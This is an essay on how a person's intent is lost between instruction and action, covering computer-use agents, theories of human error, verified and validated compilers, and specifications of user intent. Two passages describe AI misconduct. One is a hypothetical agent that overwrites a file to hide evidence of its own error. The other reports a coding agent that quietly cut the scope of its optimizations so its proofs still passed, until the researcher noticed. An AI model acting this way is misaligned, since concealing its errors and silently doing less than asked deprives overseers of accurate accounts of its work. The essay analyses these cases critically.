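# Where intent is lost between an instruction and the actions that carry it out

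## The layers between a goal and an action

A machine translates a person's request several times before acting on it. A computer-use agent, an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, turns a sentence into clicks, and a robot turns one into arm movements. A compiler does a much stricter version of the same job when it turns source code into machine instructions. Each translation can drop or change part of what the person meant, and the fix depends on which one did. For example, rewording a request won't help if the agent understood it but clicked the wrong button.

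### One task, from wish to file

Suppose someone preparing a talk wants the opening slide to appear gradually instead of all at once. Their *intent* is the result they want, including any conditions they did not state. They might also want, without saying so, the text and the other slides' transitions to stay the same, and the old version of the file to be kept because a colleague still needs it.

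The person types "Add a dissolve transition to the first slide." This is the *instruction*, and it already differs from the wish because it specifies a dissolve, when several effects would do, and leaves out the colleague.

An agent may turn the instruction into a *specification*, a statement of what must be true of the result that is precise enough to check. For example, slide 1 must have the transition "dissolve", and every other slide must keep whatever it had before. The agent may instead work out a *plan*, an ordered list of subgoals such as selecting slide 1, opening the transition panel, choosing Dissolve and saving. Some agents write down both, and some write down neither. A *step* is one subgoal of the plan, still described by its purpose, such as "choose Dissolve in the panel". *Grounding* ties that description to a particular thing on the screen, here a small labelled picture.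 The *command* is the lowest-level output the agent emits, such as a left click 1130 pixels across and 412 down. The *effect* is what the command changes. In this example, the program records a new setting for slide 1 and, after a save, the file on disk differs from the old one.

*ComputerSD* (2026), which presents a method for training computer-use agents on real-time feedback, includes an example of these lower layers from a run in LibreOffice Impress, a free presentation program. The user asks for auto-save every three minutes so that they don't have to press ctrl-s so much. The agent describes its first step as clicking the "Tools" menu, and the command it issues is a left click at (251, 68). It then clicks the "Options" item at (268, 467), and neither pair of coordinates has any visible connection with saving.

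People also give instructions at different layers. The dissolve instruction names a feature of the program. In *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of tasks on real computers, one user complains that Impress takes over both monitors and asks how to keep the presentation on one so that the other is free. This request names no setting, so the agent has to find one.

Every translation in the dissolve task has its own ways to fail. The table gives one for each.

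| Translation | One way to fail |
|---|---|
| Intent to instruction | The person does not mention that a colleague needs the old file. |
| Instruction to specification or plan | The agent takes the title page for a cover and plans around slide 2. |
| Plan to step | The plan begins with selecting slide 1, but the agent goes straight to the transition panel while slide 4 is selected. |
| Step to grounded target | The agent picks "Fade", which sits beside "Dissolve". |
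| Grounded target to command | The agent has the right picture in view, but its coordinates fall just outside the edge. |
| Command to effect | A dialog box opens a moment before the click and receives it instead. |

In programming, a request becomes a specification, then source code, then machine instructions, which determine what the program does when it runs. For robots, *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from a task goal to a skill, waypoint or trajectory, which a controller turns into joint positions, velocities or torques over the duration of the step.

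### What counts as losing intent

A layer loses intent when its output allows or causes something that the layer directly above ruled out, or drops something that layer required. An agent can therefore carry out an instruction flawlessly and still disappoint the person who gave it, if intent was lost earlier, when the person put their goal into words.

Added detail is not a loss, because every translation has to supply particulars that the layer above left open, such as pixel 1130. But the word "allows" makes the definition stricter than a test of results. A plan that never selects slide 1 has lost a requirement, even if slide 1 is already selected and the result is correct.

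Intent can be lost for any of three reasons, and each can lead to the same bad outcome, such as the agent overwriting the colleague's file.

It may be an omission: the layer above never stated the condition. The user did not mention the colleague, and the agent pressed Save.

The error may be a mistranslation, in which the user asked for a separate copy but the agent clicked "Save" instead of "Save As".

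Or the environment may not have behaved as the agent assumed. The agent edited the file and then saved a copy, as asked, but auto-save had already written the change to the original.

A person who leaves a detail unstated may not hold any condition about it. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, sorts unstated details into three kinds. A detail is *underconstrained* if any reasonable choice would satisfy the user, as with a dissolve of one second or of one and a half. It is *underexpressed* if the user has a definite answer but has not conveyed it, as with the colleague's file. It is *indeterminate* if the user is not indifferent but will form a preference only on seeing the alternatives. Underexpressed details fit the definition of lost intent, while underconstrained ones contain no intent to lose. Indeterminate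 details are harder to classify. If the user had no view about speed before watching the dissolve and then finds it too slow, no layer dropped anything, because the condition did not yet exist, so some complaints about agents probably don't stem from a faulty translation.

The agent may also not have been pursuing the user's goal in the first place. For example, it might overwrite the file because the old version contains evidence of an error it made earlier. It clicks "Save" at the same coordinates as in the case of mistranslation, but here it may have perfectly translated a goal the user never wanted into a plan, steps and commands. Ram and colleagues allow for this case by separating the bearer of an intent from its executor, since a system may act on the user's intent or on goals of its own. Their review covers only systems that act on the user's intent. Mistranslation and a separate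 goal call for different remedies, because more accurate clicking would fix the agent that hit the wrong button but would make the agent with its own goal more effective.

### Mistakes and slips

Psychologists classified human errors in a similar way decades ago. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend to perform. The paper draws on roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from Norman's own collection, and excludes errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems.

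The psychologist James Reason calls those other errors *mistakes*. In his 1990 definitions, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes, a mistake is a failure of judgement or inference in selecting an objective or in specifying the means to it. Slips and lapses are failures to execute or remember a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan behind it was good. The usual shorthand, wrong intention versus wrong execution, is a little too narrow because pursuing a sound objective with a bad plan is also a mistake. Reason thought mistakes were much harder to detect. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation reproduces, he points out that the ideal plan is often not obvious, so mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time and remain a matter of debate even after they are noticed.

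Several of Norman's slips would fit in the table above. A *description error* is a failure of grounding. The person has the right intention but describes the act too loosely, and so puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size of opening. In a *mode error*, the person misjudges the situation. Norman's example is an experimental text editor in which users who correctly typed "edit" to insert the word, not realizing the program was in command mode, destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage.

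These categories presuppose that the person who has the intention also performs the act, so they become ambiguous when an agent acts for the user. If the agent reads "first slide" as slide 2 and then works flawlessly, it has made a mistake from its own perspective, because it adopted the wrong objective. To the user, whose intention was right, the same error looks like a slip. Naming the translation that failed is less confusing than calling the error a slip or a mistake.

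Norman also explained why people can miss their own slips. A driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror said "window", and kept repeating the request as the passenger grew more confused. On Norman's reading, the driver's monitoring of speech covered whether "window" came out clearly, but could not detect that it was the wrong word. He concludes that an intention and an act can be compared only at the same level of specification. Nobody can judge hand movements on a steering wheel directly against "drive home", so each level needs its own feedback. Likewise, nobody can judge (251, 68) directly against a wish for fewer keystrokes.

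### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Four years later, *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) treated the problem as one of interface design. It describes two gulfs between a person and a machine. The *gulf of execution* runs from the person's goals to the state of the system, with an intention such as "format this paper" at the top and the shuffling of bits at the bottom. The *gulf of evaluation* runs the other way, from the state of the system to the person's judgment of whether they got what they wanted.

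Their example of the second gulf is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the level rises, but the display shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it over time and work out the rate mentally. The dissolve presents the same problem. A slide at rest looks the same with or without the transition, so the user has to play the presentation to find out whether it is there.

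Practice helps a user cross the gulf between a goal and a command faster, but it doesn't make the gulf smaller. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert in the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" and finds that his fingers have typed "dw". This feels direct, they argue, but the user is still translating the goal into a command, and practice has only made the translation automatic. A higher-level language does reduce the user's work because the machine does part of the translation, but such a language is usually less general.

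A computer-use agent carries this much further, since the user states an outcome and the agent finds the means. The gap between goal and action remains, and errors can still occur within it. Evaluation may even become harder, because a user who delegates may see only the end result and not the intermediate screens they would see if they clicked through the menus. Even before execution begins, people may not know what the task should be, how to instruct the model, or what to expect from it. Ram and colleagues take this difficulty from work by Subramonyam and others on the "gulf of envisioning."

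### Three levels of intention

The gulfs have little structure between their two ends. In the literature on human action, the closest match for the missing layers is in *The phenomenology of action* (2008), by the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, which distinguishes three kinds of intention. *Distal intentions* settle on an end and a rough plan, possibly years ahead. *Proximal intentions* anchor that plan in the situation the person now perceives. *Motor intentions* set the exact parameters of the movement. Each generates the next and adds detail, in what Pacherie calls an intentional cascade. In the dissolve task, distal intentions resemble the plan, proximal intentions the grounded step, and motor intentions the command.

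The higher levels stay active after the lower ones take over. Guided by a distal intention, a person keeps checking that each part of the plan has succeeded before starting the next, and watches for side effects that would defeat their reasons for acting. A proximal intention guides the same checks for the immediate goal, and a motor intention guides fast corrections too fine for conscious control. An agent that writes a plan and never consults it again lacks this higher-level monitoring.

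The levels can conflict in people too. Pacherie describes an experiment by Pisella, Arzi and Rossetti in which subjects pointed at a green target. They were told to follow the target if it jumped, but to stop if it changed colour, even if it also jumped. When it did both, subjects corrected their aim mid-movement, in a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds, and pointed at the new position instead of stopping. Pacherie takes this as a sign that motor intentions have dynamics of their own, which proximal intentions do not fully control.

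Philosophers disagree about whether the lowest level should be called "intention". Pacherie concedes that its contents are not propositional (they do not have the form of a statement) and that people may be unaware of them, but argues that motor intentions still represent goals and cause the movements that achieve them. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, replies that some of them violate constraints that any intention should meet, and proposes a narrower set that meets them. The name matters little for machines. Ram and colleagues use the three levels to classify what users ask of AI systems, but warn that a request for specific clicks and keystrokes is not a motor intention in Pacherie's sense, because it specifies what the system should do and does not guide the user's own hands.

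### The interface problem

If an intention has the form of a statement and a motor representation does not, something has to make the two agree. *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2014) calls this the *interface problem*.

They ask the reader to imagine being strapped to a spinning wheel that is about to plunge into freezing water, with a lever on one side and a button on the other. You decide the lever is the better choice and form an intention to pull it. Your motor system then represents reaching for, grasping and pulling that lever. The intention and the motor representation surely don't match by accident, so what explains the match?

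The difficulty arises because intentions and motor representations differ in format. A line on a map and a list of written directions can have the same content, a route, in different formats. One argument that intentions are propositional is that a person can intend to cross seven distinct bridges in 48 hours without having any particular bridges in mind. But motor representations reflect the body's constraints. People can think about grasping an object far out of reach, but they normally can't imagine it from the inside, as if performing the movement.

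Butterfill and Sinigaglia consider two obvious explanations of the match between intentions and motor representations. The first is that they have a common cause. Perhaps seeing the lever triggers both. But people form intentions by deciding and planning, and what they see does not settle which intention they form. The second is that intentions reliably cause motor representations with corresponding content. Because the two have different formats, this would require a process of translation, and they write that nothing at all is known about such a process, not even how to investigate it.

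Their own solution avoids translation. The instruction "Follow this route!", said while pointing at a map, relies on the line on the map to specify the route instead of describing it. An intention might likewise contain a concept of grasping that gets its meaning from a motor representation of grasping, in which case what counts as grasping could not differ between the two. They do not claim to have ruled out every alternative. Their account also works less well for objects than for ways of acting, because a person may never have seen a particular lever before, and the experience of seeing it would already have to be partly motor. Even if the intention and the motor representation match on what grasping is, that does not obviously explain how a decision to grasp sets off the right movement at the right moment.

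Computer-use agents must also translate the target they name into screen coordinates, and the two may not match. In the *ComputerSD* run, the agent names the "Tools" menu and gives the coordinates (251, 68) in the same response, but nothing in the response format guarantees that the point lies on the menu. An experimenter can at least test this translation by recording the words and the coordinates and counting how often they match.

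## What a compiler preserves and what it may discard

Compiler researchers have defined exactly what it means for a compiler to preserve the meaning of its input, and have proved that some compilers do so. Nobody has a comparable proof for the steps from an English instruction to a click, so compilation is a useful standard for judging those steps. But even a compiler with such a proof can drop something the programmer cared about.

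### What CompCert guarantees

CompCert is a compiler for a large subset of C, a language common in safety-critical embedded software. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, proves the correctness of the part that produces code for the PowerPC processor, using Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The property is called *semantic preservation*. If the source program is safe, then every behaviour of the compiled program is a behaviour of the source program. With S for the source program, C for the compiled one, and "S ⇓ B" for "S can run with behaviour B":

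Safe(S) ⇒ for every B, (C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

"Behaviour" and "safe" are both technical terms here, and a lot depends on them.

A behaviour is the trace of a program's inputs and outputs, together with whether and how the run ends. Each event in the trace is a call to an outside function, such as one that prints, with the values passed in and the value returned. The run may stop with an exit code, continue forever, or "go wrong" by reaching an operation with no defined result. The translation has to preserve these *observables*. Everything else may change, including how long the program takes and what it leaves in memory. Leroy's model assumes infinite memory, so the theorem doesn't rule out the compiled program running out of space on a real machine.

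A program is safe if none of its possible behaviours goes wrong.

The theorem requires the compiled program's behaviours to be among those of the source, but not to match them exactly, because the source may allow more than one. Suppose a C program contains the expression `f() + g()`, where `f` prints "a" and returns 1, and `g` prints "b" and returns 2. The sum is 3 either way, but C lets the compiler call either function first, so the source has two behaviours, one printing "ab" and the other "ba". The compiler has to choose an order, so the compiled program has only one. If correctness required an exact match, every C compiler would fail on this line. The weaker relation, in which the compiled program does nothing the source doesn't allow, is called *refinement*.

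A programmer who wanted "ab" and got "ba" therefore cannot blame the compiler, because the expression they wrote did not express that preference.

The safety condition exists for a similar reason. Suppose a program divides by zero but never uses the quotient. A compiler that deletes useless divisions turns a program that goes wrong into one that works. Leroy counts this as a desirable optimization, so the theorem covers only safe programs. Excluding unsafe programs has consequences for security, as a later example of a deleted overflow check shows.

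Leroy also considers a more relaxed standard, under which the compiled program only has to satisfy the same specification as the source. If the specification is "print a prime number" and the source prints 7, the compiled program could print 11. This gives the compiler more freedom to optimize, but a change in the specification could force someone to redo the proof. Refinement avoids this because it preserves every specification that a safe source program satisfies, as long as the specification concerns only observables. The compiler therefore doesn't need to be given the specification the programmer had in mind. An agent that translates an English instruction can't rely on refinement, because the instruction doesn't define an exact set of permitted behaviours.

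### Simulation, and why separate passes compose

Leroy compares the source and compiled programs one step at a time, a method called *simulation*, because comparing whole runs of every possible program would be infeasible. The proof begins with a rule for when a state of the source program matches a state of the compiled one, for example when the variable `x` has the same value as the register that now stores it. Leroy then shows that the starting states match and that matching final states have the same exit code. The proof also shows that whenever the source program takes a step from a matching state, the compiled program can take a step that produces the same events and ends in a matching state. By induction, the two programs stay matched through a run of any length.

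Requiring each source step to match exactly one compiled step is too rigid, because some passes remove steps and others add them. So the compiled program may take several steps for each source step, or none. But if it could always take none, it could stop while the source loops forever, and the step-by-step comparison would not detect the difference. The remedy is to define a quantity that must shrink each time the compiled program takes no step. Because the quantity can't shrink forever, the compiled program must eventually take a step.

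This argument shows that every behaviour of a safe source program is also a behaviour of the compiled one. Correctness requires the converse, since the compiled program might have extra behaviours. The converse follows because the assembly code CompCert produces is deterministic. Given the same responses from the outside world, it can behave in only one way, so if the source program allows that behaviour, the compiled program has no extra ones.

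CompCert's back end passes through six intermediate languages, and Leroy proves each pass correct separately. These proofs combine. Suppose one pass turns S into an intermediate program I, and another turns I into C. If S is safe, every behaviour of I is a behaviour of S, so I is safe too. The theorem for the second pass therefore applies, and every behaviour of C is a behaviour of I and hence of S. Adding more passes does not weaken the guarantee, whereas a chain of steps that each succeed only most of the time gets less reliable as it grows.

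This requires every intermediate language to have an exact definition of what its programs mean, but a plan written in English has no such definition.

Correctness in this sense also doesn't require the compiler to be useful. As Leroy points out, a compiler that reports an error on every input satisfies the theorem, since it never silently produces wrong code.

### Checking the output instead

Most compilers in everyday use have no such proof. LLVM, the infrastructure behind widely used compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift, had about 2.6 million lines of code in 2021. Lopes and Regehr, in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, think recovering high-level algorithms from such code is too difficult. One can write a new compiler designed to be proved correct, as Leroy did, or keep an existing one and rely on a weaker check.

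*Translation validation* compares one input of a translator with its output, instead of proving the translator correct for all inputs. No program can decide in every case whether the two have the same meaning, so a validator has to reject some correct translations. The method can still give as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler if the validator has been proved correct and the compiler discards whatever it rejects. For an optimization, where input and output are in the same language, the compiler can fall back on the unoptimized version. CompCert uses a validator for one part of assigning variables to registers.

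The main validator for LLVM is Alive2 (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021). It turns two versions of a function into logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas, to look for an input on which the new version does something the old one could not. *Translation validation for LLVM's RISC-V Backend* (Briles and Regehr, 2025) gives a small example. The original divides a 32-bit unsigned number by 8192, and the new version shifts it right by 13 binary places. Since 8192 is 2 to the power of 13, both drop the last 13 binary digits, and Alive2 confirms that the change is correct.

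A bug that Lopes and colleagues found in LLVM looks just as harmless. The original code adds four 8-bit numbers in order, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, with a flag on each addition asserting that it won't overflow. To save instructions, LLVM computed *a* + *c* and *b* + *d* together, then added the results. Let *a* = 100, *b* = −100, *c* = 100 and *d* = 0. The original's running total goes 0, 100, 100, so it returns 100 without overflowing. The new version starts with 100 + 100 = 200, which is too large for a signed 8-bit number, so the flag's assertion is false and the result becomes *poison*, LLVM's marker for a meaningless value.

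Refinement in LLVM needs a separate rule for each kind of result, which Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, set out:

- If the original triggers *undefined behaviour*, for example by dividing by zero, the new version may do anything at all.
- If the original returns poison, the new version may return any value, but must not trigger undefined behaviour.
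- If the original returns an ordinary value, the new version must return the same one.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite, in which about 36,000 functions exercise this kind of transformation. It flagged 121 violations of refinement, 15 of which came from faults in Alive2 or from tests that were meant to fail. The team reported 47 new bugs, and developers had fixed 28 of them by publication. LLVM's tests had seldom failed before because they compare the text of the output with what a developer expected, without checking whether it is correct. Later extensions found more bugs. *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) reports 21 in memory optimizations, and *Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) reports 46 in the part that generates ARM code.

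Some of these problems came from vague documentation rather than ordinary programming errors. LLVM's documentation allowed at least five readings of how one instruction, `select`, should treat poison, and different parts of the compiler relied on different readings. Two optimizations could therefore each be correct under their own reading and still produce a wrong program together. Leroy's argument for combining passes does not apply here, because it requires neighbouring passes to agree on what the language between them means.

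Alive2 also leaves a lot unchecked. While compiling the database SQLite, LLVM made about 12,200 changes to functions that Alive2 could in principle check. Alive2 validated 2,314 of these changes and flagged 38, but about 2,100 timed out and more than 7,500 involved features it didn't support. It examines loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. When Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 randomly chosen known bugs, it missed seven.

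Language models can now fill some of these gaps. Liao and colleagues built a system in which a model writes either a proof or a counterexample, and Lean, a proof assistant like Coq, checks it. The system settled 147 of 148 LLVM transformations, including ten valid ones on which Alive2 had timed out after two hours. It doesn't replace Alive2, because so far it handles only integer instructions, and on 15 easy cases it took a median of 463 seconds, while Alive2 took less than a second on each.

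### A proof with every output

A compiler can emit a proof along with its code. In *credible compilation*, the proof shows that this particular output preserves the meaning of its input. In *proof-carrying code*, it shows that the output has some fixed property, such as never accessing memory it shouldn't. Whoever receives the program can check that property without trusting the compiler, but a program with the property may still compute the wrong answer.

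| Approach | Who proves what | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | Developers prove once that the compiler is correct for every program | The proof assistant, and the definitions of both languages |
| Translation validation | A validator compares input and output after each run | The validator, unless it has a proof of its own |
| Credible compilation | The compiler supplies a proof for each output | The program that checks those proofs |

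Until recently, developers chose between these approaches largely by intuition. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, build the same three optimizations twice in a compiler called Axon. One set used full verification and the other used credible compilation, which Rinard groups with translation validation. The optimizations remove code that can never run, remove assignments whose values nothing reads, and work out constants in advance.

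Verification took roughly ten times as much effort as the credible approach. For removing unreachable code, the agent spent 18 minutes on the credible version and almost six hours on the verified one, which came with more than 4,300 lines of proof. The ratio was about 20 for this optimization and about 8 for the others. But the credible versions depend on a shared proof checker, which the agent also had to extend and re-verify. Including that work lowers the ratios to between 3.5 and 4.3, which is probably the better guide for a team without a mature checker.

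The agent also kept reducing what it had to verify. It first replaced unreachable instructions with an instruction to halt instead of removing them, because leaving the layout alone made the proof easier. Its first dead-assignment pass handled only three of nine kinds of assignment. The correctness theorems still held, since an optimization that does less, or even nothing, is still correct. The proofs showed that compilation preserved a program's meaning, but not that the agent had followed Rinard's instructions, so Rinard had to notice the cuts and tell the agent to reverse them.

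Credible compilation is convenient, but it takes extra time on every run because it has to check a proof. On the largest test program, checking the proof for the constants optimization took about 16 times as long as the optimization itself. The whole process still took only about a tenth as long as the verified version, for which the agent had chosen slow algorithms that were easier to reason about. On small programs the verified version was often faster because it had no proof to check.

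Agents can also write the proof afterwards if the translator didn't produce one. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) applied this approach to 519 C programs that a language model had rewritten in Rust. Agents proved 486 of the translations correct and found three that were wrong, at an average of 23 minutes and $2.91 per translation. Each proof is a chain of refinements, and only one link is specific to the program, so the agent doesn't have to prove the others again.

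Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, did the same for 35 real contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Each proof relates the deployed code to a readable specification. The agents needed between 6 and 35 hours for each of the nine contracts measured in detail. That is a long time for an ordinary program, but perhaps not for a contract that controls large sums and nobody can change after deployment.

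### The commuting square

A chain of translations often mixes tools with very different guarantees. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) describes a platform for such chains, which translates a program from one language to another until it reaches one in which a solver can answer questions about it. AI models wrote all the code and most of the paper's text, and no human reviewed either for semantic correctness. However, Lean has checked the core theorems, and the project aims to get reliable answers from translators that nobody trusts.

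Its basic device is a *commuting square*. There are two ways to find out what a program *p* does. One is to run it. The other is to translate it, run the translation, and convert the result back into the terms of the original language. The translation is faithful on *p* if both give the same answer:

π(I_A(*p*)) = π(Λ(I_B(T(*p*))))

T is the translator, and I_A and I_B run programs in the source and target languages. Λ converts the target's behaviour back, and π keeps only the observables that the translator is meant to preserve. The platform compares the two sides step by step. This is easier than the proofs above because it only requires running programs, but a pass covers only the program and inputs tested.

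When the two sides differ, the check reports the first step and the first observable where they differ. In one case, a two-instruction program for the RISC-V processor jumped to an address that held no instruction. Both sides agreed on every value after the jump. At the next step, the direct run halted because there was nothing to execute, while the translated version continued with "halted" still false. The agent that wrote the translator had forgotten to model the case where an address holds no instruction. The platform reported step 1 and the field "halted". It could also identify the faulty translation, because it checks each translation in a route separately.

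Squares don't always combine. Suppose the middle language of a two-hop route records a result and an error flag, and the second translator preserves only the result. If converting back to the source language requires the error flag, both squares can pass while the whole route gives a wrong answer. Kirsch's theorem therefore requires that the conversion back across the first hop not depend on anything the second hop discards.

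Where the condition holds, a route is only as good on each axis as its weakest hop. One axis is the strength of the evidence. If one hop has a guarantee for all programs and the next has only a check on the current program, the route has only a check on the current program. Another axis is direction. If any hop may add behaviours, the whole route may too. The remaining axes are cost and the set of observables that survive. The weakest hop may differ from axis to axis, so a route can be worse than any of its hops. If one hop loses timing and another loses the contents of memory, the route loses both.

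A route is faithful for a given program if the squares pass at every hop for that program and the conversions back fit together, even if the route's translators have no other evidence behind them. But the hop from C to RISC-V has no square. The platform uses gcc, an optimizing compiler, for that hop, and Kirsch considers the square the wrong tool for optimizers, which rearrange and delete steps. Full simulation suits them better.

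A more worrying weakness of the square is that comparing two versions can't reveal an error they share. At one point the RISC-V interpreter and the translator both treated a multiplication instruction as an addition, so every check passed, and only a manual audit found the error. Kirsch then planted six shared errors of this kind, and the square missed them all. A second translator, derived from an independent formal description of the processor, exposed four. An external simulator exposed all six, although it missed one until the tests compared a negative number with a positive number.

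### What a correct compiler can lose

Suppose a program reads a password, checks it, and then overwrites it with zeros so that it doesn't stay in memory. Because nothing reads the zeros, the compiler treats the overwrite as a *dead store*, a write with no effect on the result, and deletes it. The program's inputs and outputs don't change, but the password is still in memory, where a later bug might expose it.

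Timing can leak secrets in a similar way. If a program takes one branch when a bit of the key is 1 and another when it is 0, an attacker who measures the running time may be able to work out the key. Careful programmers therefore write *constant-time* code, which does the same work in both cases. To choose between *a* and *b*, they might compute (*a* AND *m*) OR (*b* AND NOT *m*), where *m* is all ones or all zeros. An optimizer may replace this expression with an equivalent branch, which produces the same result but makes the running time depend on the secret.

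The compiler can also delete a check. In C, signed integer overflow is undefined behaviour, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. A programmer who is worried about overflow might write `if (x + 100 < x)`, expecting the sum to wrap round to a negative number. If `x + 100` never overflows, this condition is always false, so the compiler can remove the check and the code that handles the overflow. In 2009 gcc removed a null pointer test from a Linux network driver for a similar reason. The code had already used the pointer one line earlier, so the compiler assumed that it wasn't null.

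D'Silva, Payer and Song named this problem in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (2015). An optimization falls into the gap if it preserves what the source program computes but breaks a security guarantee the program provided. Several standard optimizations do this despite having correctness proofs. The paper traces the gap to proofs that model the state of the program but not that of the underlying machine. This explains the password and timing examples well, since Leroy's list of observables includes neither memory contents nor running time. It explains the deleted check less well, because the theorem did not apply to that program, which was unsafe on exactly the inputs the programmer was worried about.

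The compiler did not lose the programmer's intent, if losing intent means dropping something that the layer directly above required. In C, assigning zero to a variable means that later reads will return zero, and the compiler preserved that. The intent was lost earlier, when the programmer expressed "erase this from the machine" as an ordinary assignment. In the programmer's defense, standard C long offered no reliable way to express it. The practical remedy is to extend the language, as the 2023 version of C does with `memset_explicit`, a function for erasing sensitive data whose calls the compiler is not supposed to optimize away.

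The same question arises whenever someone chooses what a proof will compare. In the Ethereum proofs, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou compare final account states and return values, but not fees, error data or the events a contract logs. A contract could therefore pass and still log the wrong events, which would affect any outside software that relies on them.

Leroy's theorem concerns complete programs, but real code often runs alongside other people's code. Research on *secure compilation* addresses this weakness. A source language may prevent a library from reading another module's private variables, but once both are compiled to machine code, the library may be able to read any address. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) studies a family of stronger conditions called *robust property preservation*. If a program has some property no matter what source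 code it is linked with, then the compiled program must have it no matter what machine code it is linked with. For properties of single runs, this means that if an attacker can bring something about at the machine level, some source-level code could have brought it about too, so the compiler introduces no new attacks on those properties.

Some security properties can only be checked by comparing several runs of a program. Confidentiality is one, because it requires that runs with different secrets look the same from outside. A correct refinement can violate it. If a program holds a secret bit and its source allows it to print either 0 or 1, a compiled version that always prints the secret bit is a correct refinement, but it reveals the secret. Abate and colleagues define versions of their condition for such properties too, but the strongest ones remove some of the freedom that refinement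 gives a compiler to resolve choices. None of this protects a program's timing unless the trace includes timing.

### Bugs outside the proof

The best evidence of how much a proof helps in practice comes from Csmith, a tool that Yang, Chen and colleagues describe in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). It generates random C programs without undefined behaviour, compiles each with several compilers, and looks for disagreements in the results. Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in gcc and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid inputs and silently produced wrong code for others.

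Csmith at first found bugs in CompCert too, but they were in parts that the proof didn't cover, such as an early stage of the front end. In one case, CompCert generated an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field because the formal description of the processor didn't include the limit. The team found in CompCert none of the optimizer bugs that turned up in every other compiler. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could not find any wrong code from CompCert's development version.

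*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern in three systems that keep data consistent across several machines. None of the 16 bugs it found was in the protocols that the developers had verified. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the network and the disk, where the proofs had assumed behaviour that the operating system doesn't guarantee. Three were in the specifications, which can fail to capture what users mean, and two were in the verification tools.

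Checking tools have had bugs elsewhere too. While building Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that made its underlying solver give wrong answers. Of the 24 defects Kirsch lists in the translation platform, seven were in the checks themselves. One piece of code read the verdict of an external proof checker by searching its output for the word "VERIFIED". The checker printed "NOT VERIFIED" when a proof failed, so every proof appeared to pass. Valid proofs could not have exposed the mistake, which was found only when the platform submitted a bogus one.

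## From a request to a program

Nobody can prove that a program fulfils a request in English until someone has restated the request precisely. If that restatement is wrong, even a perfect compiler will produce the wrong result.

### Two ways to remove duplicates

Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that this request has two reasonable readings. The function could keep one copy of each number, turning [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], or it could remove every number that occurs more than once, leaving [1, 3, 4].

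A language model typically responds with something like this:

`return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`

The line makes each number a key in a dictionary, which can't hold the same key twice, and then turns the keys back into a list. It keeps one copy of each number. The code runs and looks sensible, but it is wrong for a user who wanted [1, 3, 4].

A *postcondition*, a statement that must hold after the program has finished, can separate the two readings. Lahiri's postcondition for the second reading has two parts:

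- Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input.
- Every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

The model's answer, [1, 2, 3, 4], fails the first part because 2 occurs twice in the input.

However, the list [4, 3, 1] satisfies both parts of this postcondition, and so does [1, 1, 3, 4], because neither part limits how often a number may appear in the result. The user may not care about the order but probably doesn't want an extra 1. So a specification can settle the ambiguity that someone noticed and still miss another requirement.

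*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) examines a dataset in which GPT-4 wrote both specifications and programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. One task was to remove every element that appears more than once, but GPT-4 specified a function that keeps one copy of each such element. The dataset included only programs that Dafny could prove correct against their specifications, so this program had a valid proof even though its specification did not match the task.

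### A range of specifications

Lahiri calls the translation of informal intent into checkable specifications *intent formalization*. The specifications range from very partial to complete.

The simplest kind of specification is a test, such as `remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4]) == [1,3,4]`, which covers a single input. Code contracts, such as the postcondition above written as Python assertions, cover every input the program receives, but they detect a violation only when it happens. Logical contracts in languages like Dafny can cover all possible inputs in advance, but someone has to prove that the program satisfies them. Domain-specific languages go furthest, with specifications complete enough for a tool to generate the program from them. For example, a system called 3DGen uses AI agents to translate the prose of internet standards into such a language, and a verified tool then produces the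 code. It has produced parsers for 20 network formats.

More complete specifications take more work, so Lahiri suggests starting with a few tests where a misunderstanding is most likely.

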